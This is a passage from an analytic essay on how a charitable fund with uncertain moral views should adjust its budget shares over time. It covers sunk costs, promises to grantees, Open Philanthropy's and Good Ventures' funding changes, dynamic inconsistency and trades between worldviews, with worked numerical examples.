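- Giving the last $10 million to B's ordinary projects is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 units.

The fund should finish the trial, but it should not start the same trial today, because $30 million in B's projects would be worth 0.7 × 30 = 21 units. Finishing is right at any credence above about 0.18 in the worldview that favors the trial, while starting requires a credence above 0.4. Between those two credences, a funder can consistently complete work that it would no longer begin, because the remaining cost is lower than the full cost.

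The result depends on how far the work has got and how much it would cost to stop. If the fund had spent only $5 million, the other $25 million would be worth 17.5 units in B's projects, and the fund should stop. If instead $10 million remained to be spent and shutting down the trial would cost $3 million, finishing would cost only $7 million more than stopping.

A fund that follows the proportional rule does not need to compare A's units with B's. A's representative decides how to use A's money, and finishing the trial, at 45 units for $10 million, is far better than A's ordinary projects. The fall in credence affects only what A can afford. With $30 million a year, A can easily finish the trial. Under the lifetime method, finishing would take A's entire budget for year 3. At a credence of 0.05, A would have to spread the work over two years or borrow from B.

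### Whether past effort can be a reason

The $20 million already spent on the trial is a sunk cost, and it affected the calculation only by reducing what was left to pay. Many people would give it more weight. *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy* (Doody 2020) offers a definition that separates this extra weight from the effect on remaining costs. You honour sunk costs if you choose to carry on but, with everything else held fixed, would have stopped had you not sunk the costs. For example, someone who paid $100 for an opera ticket honours a sunk cost if she goes reluctantly but would have stayed at home had she found the ticket in the street.

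A funder deciding whether to finish a trial that is two-thirds complete can imagine that another donor paid for the work so far and handed over the trial for free. The funder has good reason to finish its own trial if it would finish the donated one. If it would close the donated trial but still wants to continue its own, it is probably being swayed by the money it has already spent.

Past spending can still be evidence of a project's value. Conversable Economist's *Sunk Costs* (2011) reports a theory in which a decision-maker has forgotten the original forecast of that value and uses the amount invested to help reconstruct it. Foundations do lose this kind of knowledge when staff leave. But a large past investment mainly shows that earlier staff thought the trial would do well by A's standards. It is little evidence of whether those standards are right, which is the question the fund has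 just reconsidered. And if the fund kept the original memo, the amount spent adds no further information.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly defended the more ambitious claim, that past effort can matter in itself, in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes a passage in which Kelly considers people who made great sacrifices for a valuable project but can no longer complete it. Someone else may be able to finish it, and so to decide whether those people laboured in vain. Kelly calls this redeeming their efforts, and thinks a person can reasonably want to do it.

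Kauppinen's *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* similarly treats a past investment as sunk only if nothing you can do, now or later, will make a noteworthy difference to its value for you. The price of an unwanted concert ticket is sunk in this sense, but years of work on a relationship that might still recover may not be. The argument concerns a person's own good and explicitly leaves moral considerations aside, so it applies poorly to a foundation spending money on other people.

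In *Sunk Costs*, Brian Weatherson (2004) replied that Kelly needed a fuller account of which past actions deserve redemption. His counterexample was the baseball player Tony Clark. The Boston Red Sox kept playing Clark every day long after it was clear that he would not justify his $5 million salary, and doing so redeemed nothing.

A change in moral credence makes Weatherson's question harder to avoid. Kelly's examples involve finishing something valuable, and the fund now has a credence of only 0.3 in the worldview that makes the trial valuable. The value of redeeming the early work should fall with the value of the trial. In the version with $25 million left to pay, stopping beats finishing by 4 units. Redemption would have to be worth more than 13 units on A, almost a third of the trial's value, for finishing to come out ahead. Redemption could plausibly settle a close decision, particularly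 where volunteers or patients took risks, but few others.

Doody defends honouring sunk costs on social grounds. People depend on partners whose behaviour they can predict, and someone who abandons projects looks either fickle or bad at judging bets. Doody argues that people have therefore come to want, for its own sake, a flattering story to tell about their past choices, and that acting on this desire need not be irrational. A foundation's partners do value predictability, but the foundation can provide it by publishing its exit rules and keeping to them, which costs less than finishing projects it no longer believes in. Giving its founders a flattering story is not a good use of A's or B's money.

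In one situation, people lose nothing by sticking with a past choice. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) describes work by Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie on people whose preferences are incomplete, meaning that they neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. Such people can reasonably stick with what they first chose, for consistency and stability. Moral uncertainty produces many cases like this, because the fund may have no way to weigh a trial that matters on A against a campaign that matters on B. The argument gives the fund a way to choose in these cases, but it doesn't help when the fund can tell that stopping is better.

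### Promises, reliance and knowledge

Much of what people call honouring sunk costs is a response to something that still exists. A funder's promise to support a clinic for three years is a reason to pay in the third year. Even without a promise, a clinic that turned down another donor because it expected support will suffer if the money stops. And if the fund's staff have spent five years learning how vaccine trials work, they can run the next one more cheaply. All three reasons would pass the test of the inherited project, provided the fund also inherited the promises, the dependent clinic and the trained staff.

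A change in credence affects these reasons differently. Breaking a promise is wrong on most moral outlooks, so a promise keeps nearly all its force when A becomes less credible. In the version of the trial where stopping wins by 4 units, a promise worth more than 4 units on both worldviews would reverse the decision, whereas redemption had to be worth 13 units to do so.

A grantee's reliance on a fund gives it a weaker claim to further support as time passes and when it has had notice. A grantee that learns two years ahead that its support will end can look for other donors, and at some point it has no further claim. This is a reason for the fund to announce a change of mind early, even before it has settled the new shares.

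Knowledge makes the next dollar more productive in A's field, so a fund that maximises expected value should give A somewhat more money. Under the proportional rule, that knowledge gives A's representative a reason to continue with vaccine trials but does not entitle A to a larger share.

### Which share pays for an old promise

Suppose that in year 2 the fund promised A's grantees $40 million in each of years 3 and 4. A's annual share then drops to $30 million. The fund will keep its word, so the two worldviews have to settle who bears the cost. Over years 3 to 5 they would receive these amounts, in millions of dollars:

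| Who pays for the promise | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, repaying any shortfall in year 5 | 90 | 210 |
| A up to its annual share, then B | 110 | 190 |
| Both, by their credences when the fund made the promise (60/40) | 122 | 178 |
| Both, by their current credences (30/70) | 146 | 154 |

In the last row, the whole fund owes the promised money, so B, as the larger owner, pays 70 per cent of it. This gives A's representative an incentive to sign as many long grants as possible before a review, even though Lloyd's principle that present credences set every share might seem to favour this rule. The promises leave A $56 million better off than in the first row, and B pays for them without having agreed to any. One of the forum commenter's conditions, aimed at a similar problem, was that a theory that puts itself into debt should not be able to pass that debt to others merely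 because its credence fell, though the commenter wondered whether there should be exceptions.

Charging A first is therefore the better default, but A's share won't always cover its promises. If the credence in A fell to 0.1, A's share over three years would be $30 million, and the promises would still cost $80 million. The grantees made their agreement with the fund as a whole, so the other $50 million has to come from B. B's representative gets something in return, because B's own grantees will see that the fund keeps its promises even when a cause loses favour. A fund that wants to protect B from such large bills should limit how much of a future budget any worldview can promise.

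### How much Open Philanthropy had promised

In practice the limit can be very loose. In 2023 Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen of Open Philanthropy explained why the organisation was reducing its annual support for GiveWell's recommendations. They mentioned that about 75 per cent of the internal spending projected for 2024 in its global health and wellbeing portfolio was based on budget commitments made in earlier years to programme officers, the specialists who choose grants in a field. New programmes usually came with large multi-year commitments, because good candidates would not otherwise take the job.

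Commitments on a similar scale would severely restrict the running fund. If it had promised three-quarters of each worldview's year 2 budget for year 3, A would have $45 million locked in, and its share could not fall below 0.45 however far its credence fell. If the same fraction carried over each year, the minimum would be about $34 million in year 4 and $25 million in year 5, so the fund could not fully match its new credence until year 5. Commitments this large make adjustment gradual even if no one has chosen that as a rule.

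Open Philanthropy had made these commitments to its own staff, and they covered one portfolio in one year. Its assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021, it had found more to fund in global catastrophic risks, and it was reconsidering the balance between portfolios, so most of what had changed was not its moral credences. Still, its leaders expected the higher funding bar to affect decisions about new programmes first and existing budgets only over time. They also expected to approve some individual grants that they thought fell below the bar.

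When most of a budget is fixed, the rest has to absorb the changes. Berger and Oehlsen gave a different main reason for cutting GiveWell's support. They said its marginal grants were close to the funding bar, so small changes in the bar determined whether those grants qualified. But they also wrote that GiveWell's funding should respond more to the bar than their other giving in global health and wellbeing, and promises protected the internal programmes.

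Berger and Oehlsen said that they felt an obligation to GiveWell and the organisations it supports because of their long partnership, and wanted to make large changes gradually and responsibly. They had discussed a possible reduction with GiveWell during the year, so GiveWell had been spending the previous commitment slowly. They then promised support for three more years, but warned that this might be their last large commitment if GiveWell's grants kept looking less cost-effective than their own. This gave GiveWell early warning and time to adjust without promising indefinite support, which is close to what its reliance on the funding required. They also continued the support because they doubted that the gap in cost-effectiveness was real and wanted time to find out.

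### The exits of 2024

Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, made a sharper change in 2024. It decided to leave several sub-causes that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any focus area. By default, it also no longer planned to enter new causes in the near term. The foundation, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision.

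Good Ventures said the reason was its leaders' limited attention. It had expanded quickly, each new area took up their time and energy, and it wanted fewer strategies, ones they felt "more bought in" on. It apologised to the affected grantees and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work. Moskovitz later added that stress and political influence were also tighter constraints than money, and that he had thought about insect welfare for a long time without being convinced that it deserved funding over chickens, cows or pigs.

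Only that last remark sounds like a judgement about moral worldviews. The shortage of attention is a different problem, which the proportional rule doesn't account for. If every area takes up a similar amount of the leaders' time whatever its budget, a worldview with a credence of 0.03 needs nearly as much supervision as one with 0.3. Small shares then look like a poor use of time and are cut first, even if nobody's credence has changed. The worldview's representative might prefer to give its money to an outside body that needs no supervision, and Good Ventures did hope that other donors would take over some of the work.

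The change was large for Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that promotes research into wild animal welfare. Open Philanthropy had been supplying about half its budget, according to the charity's *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*. The existing grant of $2 million a year would run until 30 June 2026, so the charity had nearly two years' notice. New York University's programme on wild animal welfare had funding until August 2025, which gave it about one year's notice.

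Both grantees kept the money they had already been awarded but lost future funding they had expected. Open Philanthropy had gradually increased its funding for the field since its first grant in 2019, and Wild Animal Initiative had hoped for further growth. The Navigation Fund, a newer grantmaker, then made a non-binding commitment to cover the affected recurring grants until the end of 2026, which meant about $1 million for Wild Animal Initiative. The charity still thought it would probably have to make substantial cuts. Its latest guess was that it would keep most or all of its staff and reduce its grants to academic researchers by 50 to 80 per cent.

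Those researchers had no agreement with Good Ventures and may never have dealt with it. A funder that counts only its own losses from switching would leave them out. Two years' notice also protects a grantee less when hardly anyone else funds its field. Wild Animal Initiative knew of only one other funder, the Navigation Fund, that could give on a similar scale and had some interest in its approach.

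In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed its funding restrictions. It was again willing to consider Open Philanthropy's recommendations on digital minds (whether AI systems could matter morally), which it had declined to fund in 2024. It would also again consider, case by case, a wider range of work on right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term prospects. The announcement did not mention wild animals. Digital minds had been only a possible new focus area when Good Ventures turned it down, so reversing that decision meant approving grants it had not made before. If Good Ventures later reversed its decision on wild animal welfare, the charity would already have made its cuts, and some of the researchers might have moved to other subjects.

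## Why period-by-period shares can be dynamically inconsistent

A fund that divides its budget afresh each year can drop a plan it made a year earlier, even when everything goes as expected. Economists call it dynamic inconsistency when someone makes a plan that they foreseeably will not want to carry out. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who picks the spending plan that looks best today and may reconsider it later. Even though all her forecasts about her income and desires come true, she will usually abandon the plan, because she discounts a future pleasure by its distance from the present, and that distance shrinks as time passes. The exception is someone who discounts at a constant rate, so that each year counts for the same fraction of the year before.

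A person who doesn't notice the problem keeps making plans and dropping them. Strotz called her a spendthrift, and later economists call her naive. A sophisticated person foresees the problem and can precommit by removing future options or attaching penalties to them. For example, Strotz took his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, even though this meant forgoing interest. A sophisticated person who can't precommit can choose the best plan that she will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning.

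A fund is dynamically inconsistent if it judges in year 1 that the best plan is to leave A's budget alone whatever happens to its credence in A, and then cuts the budget in year 3 when that credence falls. The same cut would be consistent if the fund had always intended to make it if its credence fell.

In one of Strotz's comparisons, the oldest of several brothers divides the yearly income of a family estate, but each year the oldest dies and the next, who has different favourites, takes over. The brother in charge can put the estate into an irrevocable trust or be especially generous to his favourites while he has the chance. A fund with changing credences is in a similar position, since next year's staff will weigh A and B differently from this year's.

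### Ord's dilemma

Toby Ord has raised a dilemma about how much a moral parliament should decide at once. If it decides only the next action or the next year's budget, and allots new seats each time, its delegates can trade support on the matters before them but cannot trade money this year for money next year, so they will miss some trades that are better according to every theory. If it meets once and decides everything, the delegates can make those trades, but they need a way to allow for credences that change later. Ord tentatively suggested that they bargain over policies that specify what to do for each way the credences could change, weighted by probability. He guessed that this was the better option, though he admitted it was messy.

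The number of branches grows fast. If the fund in the running example rounds its credence in A to the nearest tenth, there are 11 possible values a year and 14,641 possible sequences over years 2 to 5. But the delegates don't have to discuss each sequence, because a formula can cover them all. Full tracking and gradual adjustment both give a share for every sequence, including those caused by arguments nobody has thought of yet.

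Two difficulties remain. A worldview that nobody has thought of yet has no delegates at the sitting. The delegates may also disagree about the probabilities of the sequences, which they need in order to choose between formulas.

### A trade over two years

The missed trades can arise even if credences never change. Nuño Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, considered a funder that gives two causes, green and red, a constant budget each year. Suppose each marginal grant costs $1 million. In the first year, the funder makes a green grant worth 10 greens when the same money could have bought 2 reds, and a red grant worth 3 reds when the money could have bought 5 greens. If it is choosing well, 10 greens are worth more than 2 reds and 3 reds are worth more than 5 greens, so one green is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 reds.

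The second year is worse for green and better for red, but the budgets stay the same. To add some figures to Sempere's example, suppose the last green grant funded now brings only 2 greens, while the best rejected red grant would have brought 4 reds. Choosing the green grant over the red one implies that one green is worth more than 2 reds, which contradicts the first year's choices.

The contradiction costs both causes something. If the funder had moved $1 million from red to green in the first year and back again in the second, the results would have changed as follows:

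| Cause | Year 1 | Year 2 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Red | −3 | +4 | +1 |

This is a Pareto improvement, and constant budgets rule it out. It is also hard to carry out one year at a time. Red's representative gives up $1 million first, and by the second year green's representative has already benefited. If the fund then returns to its usual split, red never gets its money back. A representative who foresees this will refuse the loan unless the fund can bind itself by some kind of contract.

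Richard Ngo, commenting on Sempere's post, pointed out that constant budgets would cause the same problem for a funder with only one worldview. He suggested letting each worldview save its budget for later years or borrow from them. In the example, red could save $1 million for the second year, losing 3 reds and gaining 4, while green could spend $1 million of its second-year budget in the first, gaining 5 greens and losing 2. Each gains as much as before, without a deal between them. A foundation with a large endowment could easily arrange this, so the example is a stronger objection to rigid yearly budgets than to dividing money by worldview.

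Ngo still thought trade between worldviews was useful, but he warned about loans whose repayment depends on the borrower's own judgement. A worldview focused on AI risk might become more alarmed each year and borrow more each time from one focused on factory farming, promising to repay when its alarm subsided. The separate budgets exist partly to protect each worldview in case the other is badly wrong, so the lender shouldn't assume that the borrower's alarm is as likely to fall as to rise. Ngo suggested asking the borrower for concrete predictions about what would make it more or less alarmed, though he noted that this would take a lot of new intellectual work.

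Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, defended steady budgets on practical grounds. If funding for animal welfare went from $100 million to $20 million and then to $300 million, few organisations in the field could survive for long. Sempere agreed, and suggested rebalancing every few years. The need for steady funding limits how large the trades should be, but moving one grant in each direction would hardly threaten any organisation's survival.

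### Incommensurable worldviews

Sempere preferred that the funder decide how much it values each cause relative to the others and apply those values consistently. He disliked the idea of valuing a salmon at 0.01 per cent of a human at one time and at 10 per cent at another. Michael St Jules replied that this assumes away much of the problem of moral uncertainty, since there is no uncontroversial scale on which to compare different moral theories. He added that a funder should divide its money between worldviews, not causes. Each worldview has its own view of how salmon compare with humans, which doesn't change when this year's salmon projects are poor.

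This is a good defence of a funder whose choices imply no stable exchange rate. If greens and reds are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, the figures of 0.6 and 2 are side effects of how the funder divides its money and don't measure anything it believes.

But the defence doesn't justify missing the trade, because the table above doesn't convert greens into reds. Each representative counts only what its own worldview values, and each ends up with more of it. St Jules seems to accept this much, since he favoured the property rights approach partly because its representatives can trade and lend.

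Incommensurability can make such losses more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, whom God commands to sacrifice his son Isaac. If obeying God and saving Isaac are incommensurable, Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain and then, at its foot, just as reasonably turn back. Yet together these choices are definitely worse than staying at home, because the trip has already damaged Isaac's trust in him.

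Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, argued that an agent who always follows the theory she finds most credible will choose consistently over time without comparing value across theories. They thought the main rival approaches either led to self-defeating sequences of choices or needed such comparisons. Gustafsson later changed his mind. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, he argues that following the favourite theory can also recommend a sequence of choices that is worse, in expected moral value, according to every theory the agent finds at all credible. He finds the same problem in several other approaches that avoid comparisons between theories. Avoiding these comparisons therefore does not reliably prevent self-defeating choices, although representatives who can make binding trades over time may recover some of the loss.

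A funder has a better excuse for missing a trade if it lacked the information to find it. To find the one in the table, the funder would have needed to know in the first year what the second year's grants would be like. In a footnote to *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere allows that the research might cost more than the trades would gain. He doubts this in Open Philanthropy's case, because he thinks better estimates would cost less than $10 million and its backers have tens of billions. His view seems plausible for global health, where he considers estimation fairly advanced, but less convincing for work on the distant future, where he calls estimation very rudimentary.

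### A credence about to change

The other half of Ord's dilemma concerns changing credences. In an invented example, a fund has a credence of 0.5 in worldview A. Over the coming year it will study an argument that is equally likely to raise this to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2. Next year's budget is 100. Each worldview's money does good equal to the square root of the amount, by that worldview's own standards, so quadrupling its budget doubles what it achieves.

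If the fund fixes the shares now, each worldview gets 50 and achieves √50, or about 7.07. If the shares instead follow the fund's credence, A gets 80 or 20 and achieves 8.94 or 4.47. Both worldviews then average 6.71. A guaranteed budget of 45 would also achieve 6.71, so each representative would give up as much as 5 to avoid the gamble, if they accept the fund's probabilities.

Judged by those probabilities, fixed shares are better for both worldviews. But once the argument has moved the fund's credence in A to 0.8, A's representative will want 80, and A will get it under the proportional rule. A naive fund announces an even split and then abandons it, while a sophisticated fund either finds a way to bind itself to that split or expects from the start to reset the shares.

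### Whose probabilities the representatives use

The fund is unsure whether A is true, but in models such as Lloyd's, A's representative is certain of it. Someone certain of A should expect good arguments to favour it. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the credence rises to 0.8, given that A is true, is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8. A's representative therefore values tracking at 0.8 × 8.94 + 0.2 × 4.47, or about 8.05, well above the 7.07 from fixed shares. B's representative gives the same 0.8 chance to the argument favouring B and so also values tracking at about 8.05, which means both would now vote for it.

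The same thing happens with any evidence that bears on which worldview is true. If the fund's credence in A is c, and its future credence has variance v, someone certain of A expects that future credence to be c + v/c. In the illustration this is 0.5 + 0.09/0.5 = 0.68. The running fund had a one-in-three chance that its credence in A would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. If the alternative was a rise to 0.75, A's representative would have expected a credence of 0.675 in A, and B's representative would have expected 0.5125 in B, up from 0.4.

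Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove a more general result about two people who start with different beliefs and both update correctly. Under fairly mild conditions, which always hold when there are only two possibilities, each expects new evidence to bring the other's belief closer to her own starting point, and more informative evidence to bring it closer still. They cite a related proof by Francetich and Kreps (2014) that a person's credence in any true proposition rises on average, though she can't expect any change herself without knowing that the proposition is true.

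Stronger evidence therefore widens the gap between the two valuations. If the argument were going to move the fund's credence to 0.95 or 0.05, tracking would be worth 5.99 by the fund's probabilities and 9.37 to a representative certain of its own worldview.

One reading is that the representatives are overconfident. Each expects to receive 68 on average from a budget of 100, and they can't both be right. They resemble two sports fans who bet against each other because each is sure of winning. If the fund let them gamble with next year's budget on this basis, it would be acting on a confidence that its own credences don't support.

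However, 8.05 is also what the true worldview achieves on average if the fund tracks its credence, compared with 7.07 under fixed shares. This holds whichever worldview is true. If A is true, the argument will probably favour A, so the money will probably go to A, and the same goes for B. The fund can therefore see that tracking is better on average for the true worldview without knowing which one that is or comparing A's units with B's.

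The lower figure of 6.71 includes cases in which A is false and loses money. Whether the fund should care about those losses depends on why it gives worldviews shares. If it wants to do what is really right, a shortage of money for a false moral theory is no loss, and 8.05 is the relevant figure. Ngo suggested in his exchange with Sempere that a donor may have several parts with different worldviews. If the shares belong to parts of the donor whose interests count whether or not any theory is true, each part has good reason to want insurance, and 6.71 is the better figure to use.

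The case for tracking also depends on credence changing in response to the truth. If the fund's credence will move only because of a charismatic speaker who would be just as persuasive if A were false, even a representative certain of A has only an even chance of gaining, so tracking is worth 6.71 to everyone. For shares of 80 and 20, tracking beats fixed shares only if the credence moves towards the true worldview more than about 58 per cent of the time. Nobody has a way to check whether moral arguments are that reliable.

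Very steep losses from underfunding can also reverse this conclusion. Suppose the harm to a worldview is inversely proportional to its budget, so halving the budget doubles the harm. Then even a representative who is certain of their worldview is indifferent between tracking and a sure 50, because 0.8/80 + 0.2/20 = 1/50. If the harm grows faster than this as the budget shrinks, the representative prefers fixed shares. Harm might grow this fast for a worldview whose whole field would collapse without the fund.

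### Worldviews that disagree about time

A group can be dynamically inconsistent without any change in credence if its members discount the future at different rates. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give the example of a couple, Constantine and Patience, who choose whatever has the higher total value for the two of them. Each day of delay multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.5 for Constantine and by 0.8 for Patience. Offered 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, they compare 10 + 10 = 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 and take the 10. If they choose today between 10 units tomorrow and 15 the day after, they compare 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 with 15 × (0.5² + 0.8²) = 13.35 and plan to wait for the 15. When tomorrow comes, they will prefer the 10. Each of them discounts at a constant rate, so either would be consistent if choosing alone.

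Jackson and Yariv prove that this also happens with methods other than adding up values. Suppose a group ranks spending plans by a single, reasonably smooth measure, and ranks one plan above another whenever all its members do. If the members discount at different rates, the group can be time-consistent in Jackson and Yariv's sense only by adopting one member's discount rate and ignoring any different rates. Jackson and Yariv call such a ranking dictatorial. They intend the result to cover different motives within one person as well as groups of people, so it could also apply to a donor with several worldviews.

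A compromise rate fails because it can rank one option above another that every worldview prefers. The table below, adapted from their example, shows the three ways a fund can spend its money over three years, in tens of millions of dollars. One worldview gives weight only to the first year, another gives each year half the weight of the year before, and the third weighs all years equally.

| Spending in years 1, 2 and 3 | Only year 1 counts | Weight halves each year | All years count equally |
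|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Suppose first that the fund finds only the two extreme worldviews credible, and compromises between them by giving each year half the weight of the year before. It then ranks the level plan above the plan of 11, 4 and 16, although both worldviews rank them the other way around.

If the fund finds all three worldviews equally credible and puts the plans to a majority vote, it faces a different problem, a cycle in which the second plan beats the first by two votes to one, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. Jackson and Yariv show that such cycles are common when voters discount at different rates and no rate has majority support. This is awkward for a moral parliament that votes on its payout schedule, although its delegates might avoid the cycle by bargaining.

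Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the theorem depends on an assumption that a group needn't accept. Jackson and Yariv require the group to judge future plans in the same way at every date, which amounts to keeping its members' weights fixed. If the weights may change, the group can be consistent without a dictator. Each member's weight has to shrink at that member's own discount rate, with the weights then rescaled to add up to one. Constantine and Patience could start with equal weights and move to 0.38 and 0.62 after a day. They would then still prefer to wait for the 15, as planned.

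Millner and Heal defend changing weights with a story about twin sisters who each inherit half of a fortune at 60. Ada spends her half quickly, while Bertha saves. A planner who returns ten years later and judges the situation afresh would give Ada some of Bertha's savings so that the sisters have equal amounts again. Most people would find this unfair, and Millner and Heal conclude that the original division should stand.

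A fund divided between near-term and long-term worldviews can face the same choice. Suppose it has a credence of 0.5 in each and splits an endowment of $500 million equally between their representatives. The endowment earns no interest, and each doubling of a year's budget does the same amount of extra good. If the near-term representative discounts like Constantine (with years in place of days), they spend half of what they have left each year. If the long-term representative discounts like Patience, they spend a fifth. After five years the near-term representative has $7.8 million and the long-term representative has $81.9 million, which is 91 per cent of the remaining money, even though the fund's credences are still 0.5 each. Millner and Heal's formula would give the long-term worldview the same weight by then.

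If the fund re-divides the endowment by credence at that point, it takes $37 million from the long-term worldview and gives it to the near-term one, as the returning planner did to Bertha. If it leaves the two accounts alone, its plans are consistent, but its spending no longer reflects its credences.

The theorem applies to worldviews that discount future good at different rates, and some pairs described as near-term and long-term don't. A donor who favours malaria nets may think saving a child in 2040 is just as good as saving one today, and may disagree with a longtermist only about whether efforts to influence the distant future work. The theorem gives no reason to expect inconsistency between those two worldviews.

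## Agreements made before the evidence arrives

A fund that re-divides its money every year could avoid some of these losses if its worldviews agreed beforehand how the shares would respond to new evidence. Ord had policies of this kind in mind, and Karnofsky's 2018 update gave an example in which representatives of a long-term and a near-term worldview agree on two thresholds for the chance that civilisation collapses for good within a century. The long-term worldview gets more than its original share if the chance looks higher than X per cent, and the near-term worldview gets more if it looks lower than Y per cent. Karnofsky found it easy to imagine values of X and Y at which both sides would expect to gain.

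An example with invented figures shows where the gain comes from. A fund has a credence of 0.5 in each worldview and $100 million to spend next year. By then it will know whether the risk is high or low, and the two outcomes are equally likely. By the long-term worldview's standards, a dollar does three units of good if the risk is high and one if it is low, while by the near-term worldview's standards it does one unit either way. The representatives agree to move $10 million to the long-term worldview if the risk is high and $20 million to the near-term one if it is low.

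| | Budget if risk is high ($m) | Budget if risk is low ($m) | Average good, by its own standards (millions of units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term, no deal | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Long-term, with the deal | 60 | 30 | 105 |
| Near-term, no deal | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Near-term, with the deal | 40 | 70 | 55 |

Both worldviews do better on average, although the fund's credences never change. Researchers at Rethink Priorities, which studies how to divide charitable budgets, call this a bet for leverage. It works even when the two sides agree about the odds, but disagreement makes it more attractive. If the long-term representative puts the chance of high risk at 0.7 and the near-term representative puts it at 0.3, they expect to gain 15 and 11 respectively, instead of 5 each.

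The deal gives the proportional rule some of the sensitivity to stakes that it otherwise lacks.

### Deals that nobody made

Karnofsky also wanted to honour some deals that the worldviews' representatives had never made but would have agreed to before anyone knew which charitable causes would turn out to be important, neglected and tractable. He called these fairness agreements. Under such an agreement, if catastrophic risks proved larger than a reasonable person would have guessed before looking into them, the long-term worldview should get more money, as though the representatives had signed the X and Y deal at the start. By similar reasoning, a funder that found two worldviews equally appealing might owe one of them a larger share if it learned that 99 per cent of the world's philanthropy followed the other.

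Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, had already described a similar troubling case. In it, Tom and Eve think it equally likely that the universe could support about 10¹²⁰ computing operations or a number far too large to write out. Tom is a total utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible across all of time, and Eve is an egoist. Tom promises Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe is the smaller kind, and Eve promises Tom $100,000 if it is the larger kind. Tom accepts these lopsided terms because money matters much more to him in the larger universe.

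The delegates in a moral parliament would want to make the same trade. Physicists' best guess now is that we live in the smaller universe, so the delegates who care most about the distant future would have sold their votes, and the others would control the parliament. Dai still seemed to care about the distant future and did not know whether to act as if the trade had happened. Dai recognized that forbidding such trades would mean passing up Pareto improvements, but later granted in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* that a total utilitarian might reject the argument.

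One commenter on Dai's original post thought the trade might fail because the selfish part of a person could not deliver its side. In the larger universe, it would have to give up most of its comforts, and people who make sacrifices on that scale often work badly for years afterwards. The utilitarian part would then have made concessions in the smaller universe for a return it could never have collected in the larger one. This objection applies much less to a foundation, which can transfer money in either direction.

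A more general difficulty is that imagined deals can support opposite conclusions. Karnofsky thought the long-term worldview would do well under most fairness agreements, because the present looked like an unusually good time to influence the distant future and few other donors were trying. Dai's version takes nearly everything away from the same worldview. Karnofsky's representatives don't know which risks exist, while Dai's don't know the size of the universe. The forum post *moral trade impact distributions and large worlds* imagines representatives who know even less, with logic and metaphysics but no physics. It suggests that theories which add up value across everyone might then give up all their influence over finite worlds in return for control of infinite ones.

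Nobody has a principled way to decide how much the representatives should forget, so a funder can get almost any answer by choosing the starting point. Karnofsky said he was quite unsettled about how to identify these agreements in practice. A funder could do better by writing down its expectations before it investigates a cause. It could then at least compare the results with a real forecast, instead of one reconstructed after it knew which worldview would benefit.

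### Contracts with stated terms

Lloyd's representatives make explicit contracts, including some about choices the agent has yet to face. In one example, an agent has 100 units to spend now, another 100 to spend later, and credence 0.5 in each of two theories, M and N. The agent can buy goods D or E now and E or F later. On M, a unit of D is worth 10, E is worth 2 and F is worth 1. On N, D is worth 1, E is worth 2 and F is worth 10. If each representative spends half of each budget independently, the total value is 750 on each theory. If they agree to spend everything on D now and everything on F later, it is 1,100 on each. As in Sempere's example, each side gives way on the choice that matters less to it. Kaczmarek and colleagues likewise think that an agent facing several choices should give priority in each one to the theories on which more is at stake in that choice than in the others.

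Another of Lloyd's cases includes a contract that depends on an uncertain event. The agent again has 100 units now, but only a 20 per cent chance of getting 100 more. Under each theory, the other's preferred use of the later money would do harm, and the harm is much greater under M. M's representative therefore in effect buys insurance from N's representative by letting it direct all the money available now. In return, if the later money arrives, M's representative will control about 75 units of it instead of 50. At the original odds, the contract raises M's expected value from 0 to 35.7 and N's from 100 to 114.7.

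If the money arrives, Lloyd would revise the contract in light of what the agent now knows, as with any earlier deal. If both representatives had been certain the money was coming, M would have won control of only about 55 units. Lloyd thinks it would be wrong for M to benefit from the agent's earlier ignorance.

But insurance works only if people keep to terms they agreed on before they knew the outcome. A homeowner whose house burns down has profited, in the same sense, from the insurer's failure to foresee the fire. At the original odds, the contract with the smaller payout is worth about −33 to M, compared with 0 for no contract. A representative who foresaw the smaller payout would refuse to sign. Lloyd's model avoids this refusal by stipulating that the representatives believe their contracts about later choices will be rigorously enforced, but in this example M's representative would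 be mistaken.

Lloyd's rule solves Dai's problem, because Tom would never have promised Eve $1 million had he known the size of the universe. But it would also cancel the deal over catastrophic risk, because the long-term representative has no reason to hand over $20 million once everyone knows that the risk is low. Karnofsky's fairness agreements are based on what the worldviews would have signed with less knowledge, and Lloyd's rule on what they would have signed with more. When a real contract exists, a fund that wants the gains in the table has to keep to the terms its representatives agreed instead of substituting either kind of hypothetical deal. Hypothetical deals have a weaker claim because no worldview gave anything up in exchange for them.

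### Shifting weight towards the better predictor

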